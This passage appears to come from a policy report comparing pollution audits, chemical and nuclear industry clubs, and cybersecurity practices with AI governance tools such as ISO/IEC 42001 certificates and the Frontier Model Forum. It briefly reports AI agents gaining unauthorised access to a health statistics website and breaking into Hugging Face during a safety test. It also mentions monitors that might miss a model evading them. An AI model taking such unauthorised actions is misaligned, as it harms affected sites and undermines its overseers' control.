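The researchers also made repeat visits to some plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors under that system had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the college staff took the same readings, 59% of plants were over the limit.

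The table gives the results for all pollutants combined near the end of the second year. Its last row assumes that auditors never reported a passing plant as failing.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reported pass was a real one | 66% | 92% |

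Under the old system, then, about a third of the passes were false. The reform cut false passes by about 80%.

Auditors' skill and character can't explain the difference, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in 2010 worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant under the new rules.

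The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped in the reformed group at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, although something else might have changed then too. The changes also support one another, because a fixed fee does little good if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and randomly assigning auditors doesn't help much if they expect nobody to check their work.

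About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those extreme readings were genuine because the plants had records of breaking the rules.

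The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had improved most, and many were still over the limit. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. Honest auditors might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored their reports.

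Even the regulator that helped design the reform was slow to adopt it. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of policy evaluations, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 but did not put them into effect until January 2015. 3ie does not list the bonus for accuracy among the changes. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor officials can influence who audits whom.

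Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries or countries. ISO audits also differ from Gujarat's in that the auditor judges whether a management system is adequate instead of reporting pollution readings. A lenient judgment is harder to expose than a false reading, which a second visit can disprove.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI

ISO and the IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. According to a 2026 summary by CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, companies must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The standard also requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, and companies must explain why they have left any out.

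ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same design as the older standards. A developer sets its own risk criteria, and the auditor checks that it has applied them. The standard sets no capability thresholds and no limit on acceptable risk, and it does not require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

Several large AI companies hold ISO certificates. The Chinese certifier CQC (2024) awarded one to Alibaba Cloud in August 2024. Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate that December, and Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025. CEPA also lists OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as holders. The certifier SGS (2026) awarded one to Huawei in March 2026.

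These certificates cover different things. OpenAI's covers its consumer and business products and its models, according to the company's *Security & privacy* page. Microsoft has one for its Azure AI Foundry Models service and its Security Copilot assistant, and describes another for Microsoft 365 Copilot. IBM's covers its open-weight Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Huawei's covers five businesses, including cloud computing, digital energy and car technology. Google's announcement was about Google Cloud, not the part of the company that develops its leading models.

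Some developers mention the standard or hold other credentials. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites ISO/IEC 42001, which any company can do without an audit. xAI's *Security* page lists SOC 2, an audit report on how a company protects data, in its answer about certification. Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a related privacy standard. Neither answer mentions ISO/IEC 42001, though either company might hold a certificate that it advertises elsewhere.

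There is no good public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and GlobalSTD's summary doesn't include the standard. The consultancy BCG (2026) announced in January 2026 that it had been among the first 100 organisations to be certified, so the standard was probably still uncommon two years after publication. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, came out only in 2025, after Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud and Anthropic had received their certificates.

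### What an AI certificate shows about severe risks

A certificate is evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI, and that the company has put people in charge, written procedures and set up some way of correcting mistakes. CEPA notes that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers will be accurate or that people can't misuse Claude. It also doesn't prove that a company complies with the European Union's AI Act, for which European standards bodies are writing separate standards.

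A certificate is weak evidence of which developer is more careful with dangerous models. Alibaba Cloud got its certificate more than four months before Anthropic. Yet in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment, while Anthropic was among the top three companies. Alibaba Cloud may still be doing everything its certificate requires. In that case, the mismatch comes from what the certificate covers rather than from fraud or poor implementation.

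OpenAI's certificate shows a similar gap. ISO's management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, require internal audits, yet SaferAI gave OpenAI zero for internal audit. But SaferAI scored only what each company's framework promised, and OpenAI may have obtained the certificate after the scoring. OpenAI's internal auditors may also examine how it manages its products but not whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework, and the certificate alone doesn't show whether they check both.

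Security certificates have the same limitation. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers the systems that support its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows business customers which products each audit includes. A bank can use this to decide whether to trust OpenAI with its data, but the public can learn much less from it about whether a thief could steal an unreleased model from OpenAI's training systems.

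Even a thorough auditor has less to examine when a model's weights are open. An auditor can check how IBM trained and tested Granite, and whether the company responds to reports of problems. But IBM can't manage what someone does with a downloaded copy, so its management system can't cover that.

ISO/IEC 42001 could still help with some of the failures that graders have found. If an audit covered xAI's safety framework, an auditor who asked who approved the company's last launch, and on what evidence, would quickly notice that no rule tied the decision to the company's thresholds. The standard also emphasizes responsibilities, records and internal audits, and many AI companies lack governance practices of this kind.

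An ISO certificate is less helpful for judging whether a safeguard is strong enough. When Anthropic announced its certificate, it listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements the audit had validated. METR later saw unpublished evidence that lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. An ISO auditor can confirm that a company monitors its models and reviews the results without knowing whether the monitoring would catch a model trying to evade it. METR has staff who specialise in that question.

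Developers also choose and pay their certifiers, just as Gujarat's plants once chose and paid their auditors. A regulator could copy the reform by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a plant's emissions change from day to day. Deciding what counts as a pass would be harder. Gujarat had a legal limit for every pollutant and standard instruments for measuring it, whereas AI developers haven't agreed on how much help a model may give someone working with a pathogen.

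## What nuclear and chemical industry clubs achieved

Pollution audits in Gujarat had some force because the regulator could cut off a factory's utilities. Where regulators are weak or absent, rival firms sometimes form a club and set rules for themselves. Many economists expect members to shirk unless someone can punish them, while other scholars think that embarrassment, shared values and advice from better firms can be enough to make them comply (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The American nuclear and chemical industries both founded clubs after disasters, but the clubs differed greatly in how closely they checked their members.

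### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The policy scholar Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

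In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted the Responsible Care programme and required every member to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, process safety, emergencies, workers' health, distribution and how customers handled products. Companies chose their own targets, as they do under ISO standards. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

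Each year, members assessed their own progress and the chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far rivals could punish one another.

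### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using emissions reports from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap could have been due to chance, partly because few firms had joined or left the programme. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

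Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to non-members. If so, it helped to clean up the industry, but comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

Companies also chose whether to join, and larger, better-known and dirtier ones were more likely to. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove the effect of that choice. It looked for pressures that would push a firm to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

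Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the study cut their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of cuts.

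This method assumes that cleaner techniques don't spread between plants of the same firm, yet the Indian weaving companies did carry new practices from one plant to another. In the Dow example, however, such spread would make the programme look better than it was. The size of the harm is less certain. An earlier version of the research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and it found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution only in some calculations. The later version found no average reduction in pollution either.

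Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. In a companion paper published in 2013, they estimated that membership made accidents less likely. The accident and emissions results are compatible because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from its emissions falls on other people.

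The association made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Both pollution studies end before that change, so their results apply only to the programme without compulsory audits. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that a federal document credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

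### How the nuclear institute moves practices between plants

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

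Later in 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure such lessons would travel. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it. INPO circulates reports of faults and near misses, and it also has a more forceful way of spreading good practice:

1. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, who watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's standards.
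2. INPO takes its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, who have to say how they will fix each problem. It also gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.
3. Once a year, INPO gathers the industry's chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of the best to the worst performers, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes.
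4. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
5. If a company still won't improve, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The loaned inspectors help spread tacit knowledge. An engineer who spends two weeks watching another plant's control room can learn things that aren't in any manual and bring them back to their own plant.

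In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. A company with excellent reactors could still lose them because of an accident at a careless company's plant, so it had a financial reason to help that company improve.

### How much of the improvement INPO caused

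American reactors have improved greatly since 1979. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. It rose from about 56% in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A chart by the consultant Mary Jo Rogers in *Oil & Gas Operational Reliability & Safety* (2011) shows it at 90.5% at the end of the 2000s. Sudden automatic shutdowns, which often indicate a fault or a mistake, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000.

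The effect of INPO's visits is hard to separate from the effect of new federal rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. Every operator also joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

The timing also suggests other causes. The capacity factor rose most in the 1990s, more than ten years after INPO began. By the end of that decade, several states were opening their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power were buying reactors from local utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that these two changes raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Owners also closed some poorly performing reactors, which raised the average without improving the remaining plants.

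A high capacity factor doesn't prove that a plant is safe either. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a plant that had belonged to INPO for more than 20 years, discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

Critics have also doubted the regulator's willingness to act. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Washington watchdog POGO accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself and quoted an NRC official who had said much the same in 1987. But in 1987 the NRC also shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The threat of NRC action seems to have been real for the worst performers, even if the NRC was lenient with others.

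### Five conditions that favoured the nuclear club

The nuclear and chemical clubs both formed after a notorious accident frightened executives. But they differed in at least five ways, and in most of these, leading AI developers are more like the chemical companies than the nuclear operators.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
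| Shared fate after an accident | Strong, since one accident could close many reactors | Moderate, mainly through reputation | Uncertain |
| Few and similar plants | A few dozen companies with two basic reactor types | About 180 companies with very varied products | Few leading firms, but with different products and release policies |
| Little direct competition | Mostly local monopolies at first | Many direct rivals | Intense competition |
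| Confidential ratings by peers | Yes | Self-assessment only | None, though outsiders publish grades |
| A credible penalty | Insurance and the NRC | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered | Little beyond bad publicity for most practices |

Because the two clubs differed in five ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. King and Lenox hypothesize that clubs need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a member and gain nothing by protecting or harming it. The better results of ISO 14001 in the United States are consistent with this, since certified plants faced both outside auditors and environmental inspectors.

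Shared fate gives a company a reason to help others with safety, but strong competition can outweigh it. Suppose an accident anywhere would cost a utility $2 billion, and lending its staff to another plant would cut that plant's chance of an accident by one in 10,000 (both figures are invented). Lending the staff would save the utility $200,000 on average, so it would be worthwhile at a cost of $100,000. If it also helped the other company take $150,000 of the utility's business, the utility would do better not to lend them.

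INPO kept operating after electricity markets opened to competition, so a club that already works may survive some competition among its members. But a reactor that runs better rarely takes customers from another reactor, because both sell identical electricity into a large market. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and engineers, and a visitor from a rival could learn information worth billions of dollars. Developers might still accept visits from rivals' security and testing staff, provided the visitors stayed away from research on new models.

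Visits between plants are more useful when the plants are similar. An engineer from one pressurised-water reactor can quickly spot a bad maintenance routine at another. In AI, a specialist in filtering requests would have less to teach an open-weight developer, though the two could usefully compare their tests for biological risk.

Confidential ratings encourage people to admit mistakes. Plant managers would probably have hidden more from INPO if they had expected its findings to appear in newspapers. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group. But confidentiality also keeps the public from knowing which plants worry the inspectors. In AI, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute publishes its grades, but its graders see little that companies don't choose to disclose.

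*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Congress had not passed any of them by 4 December 2026. Such a regulator could do for an AI club what the NRC did for INPO, by making a penalty credible when the club reports a member that refuses to improve.

### The Frontier Model Forum

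AI's nearest equivalent to these clubs is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six companies were still its only members two years later.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three main conditions for joining. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a safety record, which includes publishing guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, having review processes that could delay or suspend a model, and supporting outside evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. The page doesn't mention inspections, ratings, insurance or penalties.

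Like the original Responsible Care codes, these conditions require a company to have a process but don't specify what the process must achieve. The conditions have not stopped members from weakening their promises. Anthropic was still a member in May 2026, after dropping its promise to pause. That change may not have broken the Forum's rules, which require only a process that could lead to a delay.

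Members do share sensitive information. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains in some detail. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
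- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

A member may use what it learns only for safety and security purposes, such as improving its tests or safeguards. The limits protect trade secrets and keep the companies within competition law. They also let a company warn a rival about a jailbreak without giving away much that would help the rival win customers.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and used the shared material to develop datasets for testing. The Forum says this led to real improvements at member companies but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were. The arrangement resembles INPO's circulation of fault reports, but it lacks inspections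 to check whether members have acted on what was shared.

The Frontier Model Forum also lacks INPO's direct pressure on chief executives. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists representatives who are mostly heads of policy or responsible AI. They may understand the subject better than their chief executives, but a head of policy who learns that a rival tests more thoroughly still has to persuade someone else to delay a launch.

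The companies outside the Frontier Model Forum are mostly the ones with the most to learn. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded, the top four are members, and the bottom five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are not. Membership doesn't fully explain that difference, since the Forum admits only companies that already have safety practices. But anyone can read the Forum's public guidance. Its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, on subjects from biological testing to the security of AI agents.

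The Forum plans to try sharing confidential information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. DeepSeek's new risk policy might help it meet the Forum's requirement for published guidelines. But the Forum also serves its members' commercial interests. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used it to exchange information about rivals that train on their models' outputs. A lagging Chinese developer might reasonably see the Forum as a group organised partly against it, and American companies might hesitate to send details of jailbreaks to a company they suspect of copying their models.

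Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a more demanding club, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Their model is FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and it can fine them or ban them from the industry. The AI companies had not said what powers their body would have and were proceeding without government oversight after a White House plan stalled.

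According to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. A club that sets strict rules faces this suspicion even when its motives are good, because the companies that wrote the rules spend the least to comply with them.

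### Who would share the consequences of an AI accident

An accident brings firms together only if it threatens those that didn't cause it. A small example occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website for Australian health statistics. Nobody died, but Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the incident prompted Australia to announce safety duties for every frontier developer, not just OpenAI.

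Other incidents have mainly hurt the company responsible. The outcry over Grok's sexualised pictures was largely about xAI, and its competitors could point out that their products had stricter limits. The public can tell Grok from Claude much more easily than it could tell one chemical company from another in the 1980s. Careful developers may therefore gain from a rival's scandal, which weakens their reason to help that rival avoid one.

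Incidents can also divide developers that host their models from those that release the weights. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. The newsletter Foundations by Axented reports that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to contain the attack. Supporters of open weights could cite the case to argue that defenders need models they can run themselves, while opponents could use it to call for restrictions on all powerful models.

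Developers' responses would also depend on how they make money. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control, whereas Nvidia benefits from any new model that creates demand for its chips. A nuclear operator could rarely hope to gain from a meltdown at another plant, but an AI developer might gain from a competitor's accident. If an open-weight model contributed to a disaster, new restrictions could damage Z.ai's business and bring customers to Anthropic. If a hosted model escaped its developer's control, the reverse might happen.

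An accident would be most likely to threaten every AI developer if it were so severe that governments halted all frontier development, or if nobody could trace it to a particular model. Even then, governments in several countries would have to act, because a ban in the United States would do little harm to a Chinese developer whose customers and computers were elsewhere.

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster and before the Cold War had ended, Western and Soviet nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators and began to visit one another's plants. They had two advantages over today's AI developers. They didn't compete for each other's customers, and a reactor stays where it is built, so inspectors could return to see whether anything had changed.

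## How basic cybersecurity practices reached ordinary firms

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers' AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people do, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The agency judged that best practice can prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, complained in another speech that too many serious incidents still happen "because the fundamentals are not in place" (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).

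Basic cybersecurity practices include installing updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in. Most are cheap, and security specialists have recommended them for decades. A few dozen nuclear operators could spread good practices by visiting one another's plants, but Britain alone has about 1.4 million businesses with staff and computers, so basic security has had to spread in other ways.

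### Which British firms have the basic protections

The best figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), for which researchers questioned 2,112 British businesses in late 2025. It covers Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and software updates.

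| | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 17% | 56% | 64% |
| Reported controls in all five areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| Required two-factor login | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Had trained staff in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |

Most businesses have fewer than ten staff, so the first column mainly describes firms of that size. Only 14% of those firms had heard of Cyber Essentials.

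Only 5% of all businesses held the certificate, but the rate was 12% among small firms (10 to 49 staff) and 35% among large ones. More firms reported having the five controls than had heard of the scheme that recommends them. This is the opposite of decoupling, because these firms carried out the practice without formally adopting it. A count of certificates would miss most of the firms that reported the controls, although some of those firms may have overstated what they do.

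Adoption of basic security practices can also decline. The share of businesses with controls in all five areas fell from 29% in 2020/2021 to 21% by 2024/2025, then recovered slightly. Awareness of Cyber Essentials had also fallen, from 16% in 2022 to 12%, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey*.

Computer Weekly (2026) reported that the government began a campaign in February 2026 to promote the scheme to smaller firms. Publicity alone may not achieve much. Among businesses that recalled seeing government guidance, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing.

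Many firms also have little financial reason to act. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only about one in twenty estimated it at £4,000 or more. As in the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm that expects to lose little will spend little, even if criminals could use its computers to attack others.

### The security poverty line

Some firms would like better protection but have nobody to install it. Wendy Nather, then a security analyst, coined the term *security poverty line* for the level of resources below which an organisation can't achieve effective security. *security poverty line and junk food* (2011), a post on Nather's blog, Idoneous Security, describes a typical case: an organisation whose one IT employee is too busy repairing faults and setting up new systems to maintain the old ones. Nather found that $2,000 would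 buy such an organisation mostly older and less effective technology, including a scanner that would list problems the organisation couldn't afford to fix.

Free software doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to install and maintain it. As Nather pointed out, a dentist's office is unlikely to employ anyone who can. In British firms with fewer than ten staff, only 3% of the people responsible for cybersecurity had a specialist IT job. Most were owners, chief executives or other managers. One proprietor said they asked their grandchildren for advice.

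*Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) lists a lack of influence among the causes of security poverty, along with a lack of money and expertise. A large bank can tell a software supplier to add a security feature or lose the contract, but a small customer usually takes what is on offer. A medium-sized British retailer or wholesaler bought a new customer database that didn't support multi-factor login, even though its IT manager objected.

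Weak security at poor organisations can also harm rich ones. Jisc, the technology body for British universities, summarises a later talk in which Nather compared the problem to pollution, because even a well-protected organisation may depend on software or services from a badly protected one. Nather also argued that most security advice suits organisations above the line. One remedy in the 2011 post was to build security into products before customers receive them, so that even a firm with no security expert could have it.

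### How encryption became normal on the web

Web encryption came close to Nather's ideal. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that no one on the network between them can read or alter it. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but 20 years later most page loads still didn't use it.

To use HTTPS, a site needed a digital certificate from a company that browsers trusted. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind. Installing one often took an administrator more than an hour, and owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse. A 2013 study found that only 45% were correctly configured.

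Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made website certificates free and automated most of the work of getting them. Software on the website's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the site, for example by placing a particular file there. Let's Encrypt then issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, and the software renews it automatically.

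Aas and colleagues attribute the success of Let's Encrypt, their certificate authority, to its being both free and automatic. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but that had not transformed the web. Automation also let hosting companies obtain certificates for their customers. Wix, which provides tools for building websites, gave all its users HTTPS, including people who had never heard of a certificate.

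Automating a protection centrally can save a great deal of work. In an invented example, 100,000 small firms might each need two hours to set up a protection that their hosting company could automate for all of them in 2,000 hours. Automation would cut the total work by 99%, and none of the small firms would need an expert.

Browsers meanwhile pressed sites to adopt encryption. Google's Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and made HTTPS the default for typed addresses in 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, October 2026) announced that Chrome now asks all users by default for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection.

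*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, gives lower figures for Firefox, from under 30% to about 80% worldwide in roughly five years, with little change since. The two browsers have different users, but in both, HTTPS use rose quickly and then levelled off.

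No study has cleanly separated the effects of free certificates and browser warnings. Much of the rise in HTTPS came before the 2018 labels, which suggests that lower cost mattered a good deal. But Google had also slightly favoured encrypted sites in its search rankings since 2014, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of government surveillance had made encryption more urgent. Among sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and were using Let's Encrypt by the end, three-quarters had previously had HTTPS from another supplier. In *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas 2025), the head of Let's Encrypt says the service can't claim all the credit.

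The remaining gap exists partly because certificates are hard to get for private addresses, such as a company's internal pages, since no single owner controls those addresses. Some large companies also still used unencrypted links that led straight to encrypted pages. Thompson and colleagues found that these links often weren't especially hard to fix but had received no attention. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most such traffic before Chrome's new warning arrived.

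HTTPS also protects less than some people assume. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used it by 2019, because criminals can get valid certificates for their websites. The practice had spread and worked as intended, but visitors couldn't use it to judge whether a site was honest.

### Email rules that most domains publish but few enforce

Email has a similar weakness, since anyone can write a false sender's address. A group of companies including Google, Yahoo and PayPal published a defence called DMARC in 2012. It builds on two older checks, a list of the servers allowed to send a domain's mail and a digital signature on each message. The owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a DMARC record that tells other mail systems what to do with messages that fail these checks:

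- *None*: deliver them as usual, but send the owner reports.
- *Quarantine*: treat them as suspicious, usually by putting them in the spam folder.
- *Reject*: refuse them.

Publishing an email authentication record costs almost nothing, yet most domains went without one for years. Forged messages mainly harm the people who receive them, while a company that sets its rules too strictly may stop its own invoices and newsletters from getting through.

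In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need a DMARC record from February 2024 to send mail to their users. Google defined a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Companies that had ignored DMARC for a decade now risked losing access to their customers' inboxes. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, found that 48% of the 1.8 million most popular domains had a DMARC record in 2025, up from 27% in 2023.

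But the new rules accepted a policy of "none". EasyDMARC found that fewer than 8% of those 1.8 million domains told mail systems to reject forgeries. Starting with "none" is sensible, because the reports show a company which of its legitimate messages would fail. But if the company never reads the reports or tightens the policy, criminals can still forge its address, and the record becomes a case of decoupling.

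In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to set their domains to "reject" within a year, and most did. This was stricter than the rule Google and Yahoo set for bulk senders, which reached far more organisations. The department could give orders to agencies, whereas Google and Yahoo would have blocked a lot of wanted mail if they had demanded as much from every bulk sender at once.

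### Logins that need more than a password

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from the owner's phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Google had offered it since 2011, but in January 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. Microsoft said that about 11% of its business accounts used it in 2020. The feature was free, but people had to find it, set it up and then put up with a slower login to prevent a theft that might never happen.

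Both companies then changed the default. Microsoft switched on a set of protections, including multi-factor login, for new business customers from October 2019 and began extending them to existing customers in 2022. It reported that organisations with these default settings had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers as a whole. Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in multi-factor login in 2021 and reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half.

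These are the companies' own figures, and neither comes from a randomised experiment. Google chose accounts that already had a working backup method, and the organisations on Microsoft's defaults may have differed from its other customers. But at least some of the improvement is likely to be real, because a stolen password alone can't open many accounts that have a second factor.

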